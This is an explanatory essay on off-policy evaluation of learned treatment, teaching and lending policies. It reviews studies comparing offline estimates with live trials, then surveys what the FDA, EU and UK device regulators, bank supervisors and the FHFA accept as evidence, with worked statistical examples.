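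A table in Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* gives the predicted and actual scores on a test marked out of 16. It also gives predictions from two other models of learning, one that estimates whether a student has mastered each skill and one that is a neural network.

| Source of the score | Fixed curriculum | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model used to design the policy | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Skill-mastery model | 6.5 | 7.0 |
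| Neural network | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The original model predicted a gain of 3.2 points, but students taught by the adaptive policy scored 0.6 points lower than those taught the fixed curriculum, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's predictions were off by 0.4 points for the fixed curriculum and 4.2 points for the adaptive policy. A model can therefore be accurate about existing practice but badly wrong about the policy it was used to design. This could also be true of the AI Clinician's disease model, which almost exactly reproduced mortality under the care recorded in its data.

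The other two models would have been a useful warning, since one predicted almost no gain and the other a loss. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill propose routinely testing each policy in several models.

They then used this method to choose a simpler policy that did well in all the models. It ordered exercises by how long they usually took and skipped skills the student had mastered. In a second experiment, students averaged 7.97 with this policy and 8.12 with the comparison curriculum. Doroudi says the models had not adequately allowed for differences in how long each student took, or for a change in the kind of students taking part. Agreement among models is weak evidence if they all leave out the same factor.

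Doroudi describes a similar case. Rowe, Mott and Lester estimated that an adaptive policy would be much better than random choices, but a later experiment found no significant difference. Both predictions came from simulating a single fitted model.

Importance sampling avoids the need for such a model, but Doroudi warns that it can rank the worse of two policies higher more often than not. Suppose the better policy's decisions match those recorded for one student in 1,000, and an analyst has 100 students' records. There is a 90% chance that none of them match, in which case the better policy gets an estimate of zero. A worse policy that resembles existing practice will then get a higher estimate, even though the estimator is unbiased.

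### An educational game that improved

Offline evaluation has also had successes. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used it to choose policies for ordering the material in a game, then tested them on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy did significantly better than both a random ordering and an expert-designed one, with a 32% improvement in a reward based on achievement in the game.

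This is good evidence that OPE can pick policies worth testing. It is weaker evidence that OPE predicts their values accurately, since a policy can win a live test by much more or less than predicted. Progress through a game is also an imperfect measure of learning.

Doroudi found that 14 of 27 experiments with adaptive teaching policies showed a significant advantage, nine showed no significant difference, and four had mixed results or showed a benefit only for weaker students. Half of the 14 successful experiments compared the policy only with random choices or another learned policy. A regulator needs to know whether a policy beats good current practice, which is a harder test.

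### Prospective tests in medicine

The review by Frost and colleagues found that medical examples are rare. One is a trial of RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its developers trained it on hospital records and reported the trial in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023). Average daily blood glucose in the 16 patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, which met the trial's main goal. None had severe hypoglycaemia, or high glucose with ketosis.

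The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the software did better than doctors would have. Patients often enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, and ordinary care would probably lower it too. Sixteen patients are too few to establish safety. None of them had a severe event, but the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

The trial also provides little evidence about OPE. The main accuracy figure from the system's development was an average difference of 1.10 units between its doses and those in the records. This figure measures agreement with doctors and doesn't predict how far glucose would fall, so the trial result could not confirm or refute it.

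A more informative study would publish predicted glucose levels, with intervals, for the policy and for usual care, then randomise patients between the two. This would test both the policy and the predictions.

### Online platforms

Website operators can check their estimates much more easily. They can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old or new version, and compare the result with an estimate made beforehand.

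In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte and colleagues (2018) compared offline estimates with live tests of a commercial system that chooses which products to show in advertisements. They found that standard forms of importance sampling did not balance bias and variance well enough. Capping large weights made the estimates more stable but reduced the influence of products that the new policy would show much more often than the old one.

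Dividing by the sum of the capped weights corrects the bias from capping only if the recommendations whose weights were capped would have performed about as well as the others. Gilotte and colleagues made the correction separately within groups of similar cases, where that assumption is more plausible, and their new estimates tracked live test results better. The choice of estimator mattered even though a computer had assigned the actions and there was a great deal of data.

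Outside researchers can run similar checks with the Open Bandit data from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. During the same week, the company used two policies to recommend clothes, one that chose items at random and one that gradually favoured items that got more clicks. A researcher can use either policy's log to predict the other's click rate, then compare the prediction with its actual click rate.

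Known randomisation rules out hidden confounding, and short horizons leave enough usable records. If a website picks one of ten products at random, about a tenth of its records will match a new policy, or a million out of ten million. If the policy has to match ten such choices in a row, only one record in ten billion will match.

Tutoring software can have the same advantages when it makes one choice after each wrong answer. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) used offline evaluation to assess 43,000 hints and other forms of help, too many for a classroom experiment to compare separately.

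Online platforms are a poor precedent for skipping live tests. They can run A/B tests cheaply, so they use OPE mainly to screen out bad ideas before testing. They also often see the outcome, such as a click, within minutes, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

### Calling mothers at random times

Health programmes can also produce randomised records. Kilkari, an Indian government programme, sends weekly recorded messages about pregnancy and infant care to millions of women. It chooses the time of each call at random, and many calls go unanswered.

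*Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) tested software that learns when each woman is likely to answer the phone. It assumes that women's preferences follow a few common patterns, so it can use which calls one woman answers to help predict which calls another will answer. For three weeks, everyone in the study got calls at random times. For the next two weeks, the software chose the times for 6,490 women, while 6,416 continued to get calls at random times.

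The trial measured how often women answered calls but did not measure their health. Women answered 46.3% of the calls timed by the software and 44.8% of those timed at random (p = 0.0006). The software group had also answered slightly more often during the first three weeks (47.0% against 46.5%), so about a third of the final gap may have been there from the start.

Dasgupta and colleagues then used OPE to evaluate a simpler rule that they never deployed. The rule was to always call each woman at the time when she had answered most often in her first three weeks. In the random group, each of the seven possible times had a known probability of one in seven, so a call at the time the rule selected got a weight of 7 and every other call got a weight of zero.

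The estimated answer rate was 43.6%, slightly lower than the rate from calling at random. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that three weeks is too short to learn each woman's preferences separately. That is plausible, since a few calls spread over seven time slots give very little information about any one slot.

The random timing rules out hidden confounding, but the estimate is still imprecise. The 25,109 calls have an effective sample size of about 3,600, which gives an interval of roughly plus or minus 2 points even if every call is independent. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the 1.2-point difference from random calling was statistically significant when they resampled the women, but it is smaller than this rough margin of error, which is a reason for caution.

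Another, subtler problem with the calculation is that the probability of one in seven applies to time slots, not individual calls. On the first day, the system phones up to three times in the chosen slot and stops when the woman answers, so good slots generate fewer calls.

If women answered 60% of calls in their best slot and 40% in the others, the system would average 1.56 calls in the best slot and 1.96 in each of the others, so the best slot would account for 11.7% of calls instead of 14.3%. Giving those calls a weight of 7 and dividing by the total number of calls, as Dasgupta and colleagues did, would produce an estimated answer rate of 49%, when the true rate is 60%. Weighted importance sampling would avoid the error in this example because it divides by the sum of the weights.

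Randomised records remove the hardest assumption, but an analyst still has to match the calculation to the way the system made its decisions. Nobody used the simpler rule in practice, so there is no live result to compare with the 43.6%. Dasgupta and colleagues could have checked directly by estimating the deployed software's answer rate from the random group's records and comparing it with the 46.3% they observed.

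### Can a trial show that personalisation helps?

Data from ordinary randomised trials can also be used to evaluate policies that assign different treatments to different people. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) presents a test of whether such a policy would do better than giving everyone the single best treatment. Personalising can bring no gain even when a treatment helps some people more than others, if that treatment is still the best one for everyone.

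A simple way to test whether personalising treatment helps is to learn a policy from half the data and evaluate it on the other half. Li and Brunskill found that the result can depend on how the data are split. In data from a trial of a drug, psychotherapy or both for chronic depression, 8% of random splits showed a significant benefit from personalisation. Their own method, which averages over many splits, showed no significant benefit, in line with earlier analyses.

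The simple method could also miss a real effect. Li and Brunskill altered wage data from a trial of 10,214 young people in a job training programme so that training would hurt one age group and help the others. Their method detected the benefit of a personalised policy, but the simple method missed it in 11% of splits.

A developer could therefore try different splits and report the most favourable one, even with data from a perfect trial. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the developer to specify the method in advance and average over many splits.

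### Which predictions get tested

The published comparisons are probably not a fair sample. A company whose policy fails a live test has little reason to publish the prediction that led to the test. Researchers may also be less likely to write up an emulation that contradicts a well-known trial.

A different kind of selection happens before a trial starts, because developers usually test only policies with high estimates. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies. Ten would improve survival by 3 percentage points, and the other 90 would make no difference. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard error of 3 points, and the developer runs a trial of every policy with an estimated gain above 5 points.

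On average, about seven policies would qualify, and four of them would do nothing. The qualifying policies would have an average estimated gain of 6.4 points but an average real gain of only 1.1. The trials would be disappointing even with no confounding and no mistake in the analysis.

A failed trial therefore doesn't prove that an estimator is biased, and an estimator's average accuracy across all policies is a poor guide to its accuracy for the one a developer submits. The regulator needs to know how many candidate policies the developer had and how it chose between them, as well as the estimate for the one submitted.

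Policies with low OPE estimates rarely get a live test, so there is little evidence on how often good policies get low estimates. The random loan approvals in Spain avoided part of this problem because they included many applicants the lender would normally have rejected. A website could also occasionally test a policy that scored badly offline, if it posed no risk to users.

Publishing predictions before the results are known would help reveal failures that otherwise go unreported. RCT-DUPLICATE has begun to do this for seven ongoing drug trials, including CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE. With almost no extra work, developers of learned policies could register a predicted outcome for each trial arm and the number of policies they had considered.

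## What medical regulators have accepted

US law allows the FDA to approve a drug or medical device without a randomised trial. The agency has approved both using evidence from patient records, usually when those patients had already received the product. A learned policy that nobody has followed is a harder case, because the records contain no outcomes from its use.

### Two legal tests

If a company sold a vasopressin rule like the one in OVISS as software, the FDA would probably treat it as a medical device. If the maker of vasopressin wanted to add the rule to the drug's label, the FDA would assess it as a change to an approved drug.

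For drugs, the law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. One investigation can be enough if other evidence confirms its result. Each investigation needs a valid comparison and measures to limit bias. Randomisation is only one way to achieve this, and the regulations also recognise historical controls. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) confirms in a footnote that observational studies can qualify as adequate and well-controlled.

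The FDA requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, based on "valid scientific evidence". That term covers well-controlled investigations, as well as partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale.

How much evidence a device needs depends on its route to market. Many developers only have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a clinical trial. New kinds of device go through the De Novo process if their risk is low or moderate, and through premarket approval, the most demanding route, if their risk is high. Software that decides when to start a powerful drug in septic shock might have no existing equivalent, so it would probably have to go through De Novo or premarket approval.

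Neither test therefore rules out OPE. A developer would have to persuade the FDA that the comparison between the policy and current practice was fair.

### The 2025 guidance on device evidence

In December 2025, the FDA replaced its 2017 guidance with *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025). In the new guidance, which is not binding, the FDA asks developers to show that their data are relevant and reliable.

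Data are relevant if they include the treatment, the outcome and the other factors that affect them, cover a long enough period, reflect current medical practice, and come from patients similar to the US patients who would use the device. OVISS would have a problem with relevance because its records lacked the source of infection. Reliability depends on how hospitals collected the data, how much is missing, and whether definitions changed between sites or over time.

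Some of the advice on study design would catch previously described faults in policies learned from records. The FDA recommends a timeline showing when each measurement was taken relative to the start of treatment, which could expose the error of pairing an insulin dose with glucose readings taken after it. The FDA also recommends a causal diagram that includes factors missing from the data, so a developer would have to name the likely hidden confounders. Developers should finalise the protocol and analysis plan before they see any outcomes.

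The guidance also warns that an analysis can discard most of a dataset. If 100 of 1,000 patients received a device and an analyst matches each of them to one untreated patient, the analysis excludes 800 of the 900 untreated patients. A developer has to allow for this when calculating the sample size. The same reasoning would apply to the effective sample size in OPE.

The FDA described the guidance as removing a major barrier, because developers will no longer always have to submit identifiable data on individual patients. This lets them use databases without names or other identifying details, which can be good enough for OPE if they keep each patient's sequence of measurements, treatments and outcomes. The FDA will also consider sources that provide only totals or averages, but a reviewer could not use those to recalculate importance weights or check the effective sample size.

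The FDA gives six examples of how developers have used such evidence. In two, records supplied either the primary evidence for approval or the control group for the main comparison. In three, they supplemented other evidence, and in one they helped meet a safety-monitoring requirement after launch. The first example comes closest to approval on records alone. A foreign registry had followed hundreds of patients with an implant for more than two years, and the FDA compared their results with targets based on published studies and a US registry of a similar device.

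The registry showed what happened to patients who had the implant. The guidance has no equivalent method for a treatment policy that nobody has used. But it lists generating hypotheses for a clinical study and developing algorithms among the acceptable uses of records, and OPE fits both.

### The 2026 draft on drug evidence

The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance concerns how many trials a drug needs. It makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default, where two trials had been the norm, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The comment period ran until 22 September.

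This does not mean an OPE estimate could simply replace the second trial. FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a similar disease. Without such evidence, the single trial has to be highly persuasive. The agency may accept weaker sources, including disease registries, when a disease is serious, is rare, or has no good treatment.

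The draft also gives one reason why good pre-trial evidence matters. A positive trial result is more likely to be false when the treatment was unlikely to work in the first place, so the FDA may demand stronger statistical proof in those cases.

Suppose one in ten learned policies helps patients, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of a positive result when there is none. About 22% of positive trials would be false. In the earlier example of 100 candidate policies, choosing those with high OPE estimates raised the share that worked from 10% to about 37%. If developers tested only those policies, about 5% of positive trials would be false. OPE could therefore make a positive result in a later trial more convincing, provided the OPE estimates are not badly biased.

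The draft lists six conditions that make a result more credible when a study compares treated patients with people outside the trial. The last is an effect so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. The FDA's approval of Prograf, five years before it published this list, shows how much that condition can matter.

### Why the FDA accepted a registry study for Prograf

Prograf (tacrolimus) suppresses the immune system so that it does not attack a transplanted organ. The FDA had already approved it for liver, kidney and heart transplants, and doctors routinely used it for lung transplants too. In July 2021 the FDA approved that use based on an observational study, and took randomised trials in other organs as confirmation.

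The study used a registry of all lung transplants in the United States, supplemented by Social Security death records. The results were therefore unlikely to be skewed much by hospitals choosing whether to take part, or by deaths the hospitals had missed.

Astellas (2021), which makes tacrolimus, reports that 90.9% of grafts survived for a year among 15,478 adults who took it with mycophenolate, another drug that suppresses the immune system. With that many patients, the sampling error is about half a percentage point. The year starts when patients leave hospital, so the figure omits those who died before then.

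An omission like that could ruin a study of a small effect, but the effect here was very large. Without drugs to suppress the immune system, the body usually destroys a transplanted lung. Even if half of the grafts would have survived a year untreated, which is a very generous assumption, the risk of failure would be 5.5 times as high without treatment. That gives an E-value of about 10.5, compared with 1.46 for deaths in OVISS.

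The table applies the draft's six conditions to both studies.

| Condition | Prograf | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Known course without the treatment | Yes, rejection of the lung | No, outcomes under usual care vary |
| Very similar patients | Broadly, all had lung transplants | Only if the adjustment worked |
| Similar care in other respects | Doubtful, since transplant care has improved | Unknown, since control of the infection was not recorded |
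| Objective outcome | Yes, graft failure or death | Yes for death, less so for the composite reward |
| Comparable starting point | Partly, since follow-up began at discharge | Yes, the onset of shock |
| Effect too large for bias to explain | Yes | No |

The Prograf case did not fully meet every condition, but the large effect compensated for much of the shortfall. FDA's *From Our Perspective* presents the case as proof that an observational study can count as adequate and well controlled when its data fit the question and it has a suitable comparison.

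Supporters of OPE can reasonably cite Prograf to show that the FDA does not insist on randomisation, but the registry study addressed a much easier question than OVISS did. Most lung recipients were already taking tacrolimus, so the researchers could count how many of those patients' grafts survived. In OPE terms, the target policy was close to the behaviour policy. OVISS had to estimate the results of giving vasopressin far more often than clinicians had given it.

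The comparison with no treatment was also easier, because the FDA relied on what doctors already knew about rejection. Almost everyone in the registry must have taken drugs to suppress the immune system, so importance sampling would have had no overlap to use. Nobody knows as much about how patients would fare if a doctor started vasopressin three hours later.

### Changed dosing schedules

A dosing schedule is a simple policy, so approvals of new schedules are the closest drug precedents for approving a learned policy. The best example is the approval of a new schedule for Acetadote (acetylcysteine), an antidote for paracetamol overdose.

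The older three-bag schedule gives half the total dose in the first hour, when allergy-like reactions are a particular risk. Two-bag schedules typically give two-thirds of the dose over four hours and the rest over the next 16 hours. According to the FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, a study of medical records from three Danish centres compared the two approaches. That study and other observational studies indicated that two bags worked about as well and caused fewer of these reactions. The FDA accepted that randomised trials would be unethical and impractical, and approved the change in November 2024.

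This shows that records can support a new way of giving an old drug. But the Danish patients had received the two-bag schedule, and that schedule does not change with each new blood test. The total dose was also about the same, so there was little reason to expect a large loss of effectiveness.

The FDA relied less on medical records when it approved a new starting dose of Vimpat (lacosamide), an epilepsy drug, for children in 2023. It judged effectiveness from existing data and used the records only to check safety. For Onapgo (apomorphine), a treatment for Parkinson's disease, the FDA had records of about 50 patients who had taken high doses for at least a year. The records showed no serious side effects, but the agency considered the side-effect data too limited to include on the label.

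Companies have also changed schedules with the help of models of drug concentration. In 2018 the FDA approved 480 milligrams of the cancer drug nivolumab every four weeks, as an alternative to 240 milligrams every two weeks. For a drug that the body clears at a steady rate,

average concentration = dose / (clearance × time between doses).

Both schedules supply about 17 milligrams a day, so the average concentration is the same. The longer interval produces higher peaks and lower troughs, and the model was meant to show that these were unlikely to matter.

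In 2021, the FDA approved dosing every two weeks for cetuximab, another cancer drug, based mainly on a model of drug concentrations. The agency also considered survival in the records of patients who had received the drug weekly or every two weeks.

Under the 2026 draft on drug evidence, a company can rely on the original trials for a new dosing schedule if it produces similar drug concentrations, or if the differences should not affect how well the drug works. In June 2026, the FDA finalised guidance on how to plan, evaluate and document the models used for this kind of reasoning (Federal Register, 2026).

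These models have two advantages over a model of sepsis learned from hospital records. Blood tests can check the predicted concentrations within days, and earlier trials have shown that the drug works at those concentrations. A sepsis model used for OPE has to predict survival after a sequence of treatments that may never have occurred.

### How often records count

The FDA's list of drug approvals that used real-world evidence has 13 entries from 2021 to 2025. The table groups them by the role this evidence played, judging from the agency's descriptions.

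| Role of the records | Number | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the main evidence of effectiveness | 8 | Prograf, Acetadote, Gamifant, Kygevvi, Nulibry, Vijoice, Orencia, Voxzogo |
| Confirmation of other evidence | 2 | Isturisa, Aurlumyn |
| Safety only | 2 | Vimpat, Onapgo |
| Supplying deaths for a randomised trial | 1 | Actemra |

Several of the eight are for rare diseases with few patients available for a trial. For Kygevvi, which treats a rare genetic disorder, the developer compared survival in 78 treated patients and 78 matched untreated ones. Some of the eight also had support from ordinary trials, including a randomised trial each for Voxzogo and Orencia.

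The list includes only approvals, so it cannot show how often such evidence fails. Walker's *FDA releases latest figures on real-world evidence use in regulatory submissions* also counts unsuccessful applications. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre acted on ten applications that contained real-world evidence. It approved five, and the evidence contributed to four of those approvals. It declined to approve four in their existing form and refused to review one. Some of the unsuccessful applications may have failed for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

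Records contributed to the main evidence of effectiveness for two of the four approvals (Acetadote and Gamifant), confirmed other evidence for Isturisa and added safety data for Onapgo. The centre had acted on one such application in 2024 and four in 2023. It also received 31 study plans in 2025, but 24 were for post-approval research that companies were required to do or had agreed to do.

Evidence from records is more common in applications for devices than for drugs. FDA counts more than 250 device authorisations since 2016 that included this real-world evidence, compared with 35 drugs, biological products or vaccines. Neither total shows how often it was the main evidence.

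Caños and Tarver's *Real-World Evidence* describes some of the 73 device examples that the agency has added for 2020 to 2025. They include software for predicting when an intensive-care patient's circulation will become unstable, for detecting signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram, and for scoring sleep recordings. In each case, the developer could compare the software's output with a diagnosis, a measurement or an expert's assessment.

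A developer can test a prediction this way for every patient whose later condition was recorded. If software warns that 100 patients will deteriorate and 70 of them do, the developer can count the 30 false alarms. But if software recommends vasopressin for 100 patients and 70 of them never received it, nobody can count how many of those 70 the drug would have saved.

None of the 13 drug approvals rests on OPE of a learned policy, and neither do the AI examples that Caños and Tarver describe. Such an authorisation may still exist, because FDA presents its lists as examples and they are incomplete. The list of 13, for instance, omits the cetuximab decision. Public summaries of device reviews may also leave out statistical methods or describe an OPE study as a retrospective evaluation.

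### A simulator in place of animals

The best-developed precedent for approving a policy is the artificial pancreas, which reads a patient's glucose level every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump.

Since 2008, the FDA has accepted the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator in place of animal tests of insulin controllers. The full version has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Its equations describe how food, insulin and glucose move through the body, and its developers based them on detailed measurements in people. Animal tests can show that a controller works in one species, but they do not reproduce how widely insulin needs vary among people with diabetes. The simulator reproduces that variation better, and researchers can run it in minutes.

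The same year, the agency allowed researchers to begin a trial in people on the basis of simulator tests. A controller that caused dangerously low glucose in the simulator would need more work before anyone tried it on a patient. One that did well could only be considered for a trial, because virtual patients do not have blocked insulin tubes or forget to report a meal.

Developers of commercial systems still had to test them on patients. The MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, had a three-month study of 124 people that had no separate control group and compared patients' results on the system with their own earlier results. Control-IQ, a later controller, had a six-month randomised trial with 168 participants. The share of time that patients' glucose was in the healthy range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

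The MiniMed case shows that the FDA does not always require randomisation for an automated treatment policy. But in that case, people had used the system for three months while sensors recorded their glucose levels.

A developer might ask the FDA to accept a sepsis simulator in the same way. The agency's 2023 guidance on computational models would cover the simulator if it were built on physics or known biological mechanisms. Developers have to define the question they will use the model to answer, and the evidence they need depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer could do. If a model were the only evidence used to approve a vasopressin policy, both the reliance and the potential harm would be high.

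That guidance excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it probably wouldn't cover fitted Q-evaluation or the AI Clinician's disease model, which was learned entirely from records. A simulator of blood flow and blood pressure could qualify, but sepsis is much less well understood than the effect of insulin on glucose.

A separate 2023 guidance covers devices that automatically adjust treatment using measurements from the patient, such as systems that control anaesthesia or blood pressure. It covers risks that a policy value leaves out, including sensor failures, delays, and how control passes back to a clinician. A vasopressin controller could have a high estimated value and still be dangerous if it kept raising the dose after a blood pressure sensor came loose.

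### Which software needs approval

Some learned policies may never need the FDA's approval. US law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that professionals normally discuss or use.
3. It supports a professional's decision and does not replace it.
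4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently.

An hourly vasopressin rule would probably not qualify, because it uses repeated measurements such as blood pressure and a doctor treating septic shock may not have time to check the basis for its recommendations. Software that helps a doctor choose a long-term blood pressure drug, and shows the basis for its recommendations, is more likely to qualify.

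In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption. It had treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Developers of exempt software do not have to show the FDA any evidence of benefit. A hospital may then have to decide whether an OPE estimate is good enough, without a reviewer who can demand the effective sample size or the underlying data.

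### Approving updates in advance

Developers may want to retrain a learned policy as new records arrive. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the planned changes without submitting a new application for each one.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, such as retraining on data from more hospitals. The second explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the new version, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a vasopressin rule could not turn it into a rule for antibiotics.

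A developer updating prediction software might have to show on 5,000 new patients that the updated version catches at least as many cases as the old one without more false alarms. There is no test that simple for a treatment policy, so the developer would need OPE or a new prospective study, and the FDA would have to agree in advance on what counted as a pass.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies decision software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressin rule would probably be in class III.

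Independent organisations called notified bodies, not a central agency, assess these devices. For class III, the manufacturer normally has to run a clinical investigation, which tests the device in people, with exceptions such as some modified versions of a device already on sale. The investigation does not have to be randomised, but an OPE study of a policy that nobody had used would probably not be enough. For lower classes, EU guidance on software leaves more room for retrospective data. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including its rules for software, so these requirements may become lighter.

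AI in devices that need assessment by a notified body also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act has its own version of a change plan. Changes do not trigger a new assessment if the developer specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The UK's device rules are based on older EU directives, which put much decision-support software in the lowest class. Manufacturers can place most devices in that class on the market without an outside assessment, so a developer could face fewer checks for the same product in Britain than in the EU. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been working to move more of this software into higher classes. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans.

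It is harder to find out what evidence European regulators have accepted, because notified bodies do not usually publish their full assessments and the EU has no counterpart to the FDA's lists of decisions that used patient records. An authorisation based on OPE could therefore exist in Europe without outside researchers knowing about it.

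## What bank supervisors and grid authorities accept

A bank in the United States can usually adopt a new lending policy without a regulator's approval. Supervisors examine how the bank tests and controls its models, and they can act if weak controls lead to unsafe lending or a breach of the law. The developer of a learned lending policy therefore has to convince the bank's own reviewers first. Grid authorities similarly set rules for the companies that run the network and for the simulation models those companies rely on, but they seldom approve a particular control policy.

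### Guidance on bank models

From 2011, US bank examiners used SR 11-7, guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

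The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. It describes three parts of validation:

1. Reviewers assess whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. Questions about overlap and hidden confounding would belong here.
2. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Back-testing, which applies a model to a past period with known results, is one form of it.
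3. Monitoring continues after launch, because customers, products and markets change.

Outcomes analysis suits a model that predicts defaults because the bank can later compare the predictions with actual defaults. The bank can't check an OPE estimate of a new policy's profit this way until it uses the policy.

A bank could still back-test the estimator on an earlier change of policy. Suppose it introduced new credit limits in January 2024. An analyst could estimate the profit from those limits using only the 2023 records, then compare the estimate with the actual profit in 2024. A change in the economy could make a good estimate look bad or a bad one look good, so testing several past changes would be more informative than testing one. The guidance does not call for this test, but it fits the purpose of outcomes analysis.

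Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank has an urgent need, it can use a model earlier and compensate by limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

The guidance covers AI models unless they are generative or agentic. A reinforcement-learning policy that sets credit limits would probably be covered, although the footnote that excludes agentic AI does not define the term. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, the agencies issued the new text to clarify their principles and make them more risk-based. They also plan a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, which The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) describes as a way to gather views before deciding whether to act.

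### Capital models that do need approval

Banks need a supervisor's permission for one important use of their own credit models. Under the international Basel rules, a bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which absorbs losses. Where national rules allow it, a bank can use its own estimates of default risk to calculate how much. For mortgages, the basic formula is

K = LGD × {Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85] − PD}.

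K is the capital required as a share of the loan, PD is the probability of default within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan lost in a default. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.999 means the capital should cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000.

A bank with €1 billion of mortgages and a loss given default (LGD) of 20% needs about €31 million of capital if the probability of default (PD) is 2%, and about €20 million if it is 1%. The bank therefore gains from a low PD estimate, so supervisors have good reason to check it.

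The Basel rules require a bank to use at least five years of data to estimate the probability of default, and to compare predicted and actual default rates at least once a year. The bank must also have used a broadly similar rating system for three years before it applies for approval. The loans in the data and the lending standards at the time must be comparable with the bank's current ones.

The last condition resembles overlap, and it shows why approval of a PD model is weak evidence about a new lending policy. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 defaults among 50,000 borrowers and 1,030 occur. If defaults were independent, chance would produce a typical difference of about 31, so the model passes. But the result is no evidence about another 5,000 people the bank has always rejected.

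A lending policy can also change default risk through the loan limits and interest rates it sets. A probability-of-default (PD) model that is accurate for existing loans may not predict that change. The bank would still need to estimate income and costs to know whether the policy was worth adopting.

### New credit scores for mortgages

The closest lending precedent for approval based on historical records comes from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies buy mortgages from US lenders, and for decades they accepted only one kind of credit score, Classic FICO.

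Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested Classic FICO against two newer credit scores and simulated how many more loans would qualify under each. FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) concluded that the benefits of switching were marginal, partly because the companies' own underwriting systems already predicted defaults better than any of the scores alone.

Congress then required a formal approval process in 2018. FHFA's final rule (Federal Register, 2019) has separate stages for testing a score's accuracy and assessing its effects on the companies' business, fair lending and the mortgage market. FHFA reviews each proposed decision.

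Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) set out the tests for credit scores. The companies would use loans bought in two periods, from March 2009 to February 2010 and from July 2016 to June 2017, so that a score had to work in different economic conditions. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months.

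The main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

KS = max over s of [F_default(s) − F_repaid(s)],

where F is the share of borrowers with a score of s or lower. If 60% of defaulters but only 25% of other borrowers score 640 or lower, the gap at that score is 0.35. A new score needed a maximum gap of at least 0.35 to pass.

The companies also collected scores for applications that had not led to a purchase, but only for the fair-lending assessment. An analyst can compare the scores of different groups without knowing who would have repaid. The accuracy test needs repayment outcomes, so it used only purchased loans.

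That gives a new score an unfair advantage. Suppose 4,000 people apply for a mortgage, and an old and a new score each rate half of them as high:

| Old score | New score | Applicants | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1,000 | 20 |
| High | Low | 1,000 | 60 |
| Low | High | 1,000 | 60 |
| Low | Low | 1,000 | 180 |

The scores are equally good. With either one, 4% of people with a high score would default, against 12% of those with a low score. But if lenders approved only people with a high old score, the records contain just the first two rows. The old score cannot separate good risks from bad ones in these records because every borrower has a high one. The new score still separates borrowers with a 2% default rate from those with a 6% rate, so it looks much better.

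The records also make the new score look better than it is. The recorded default rate for people with a high new score is 2%, but it would be 4% if all of them received loans.

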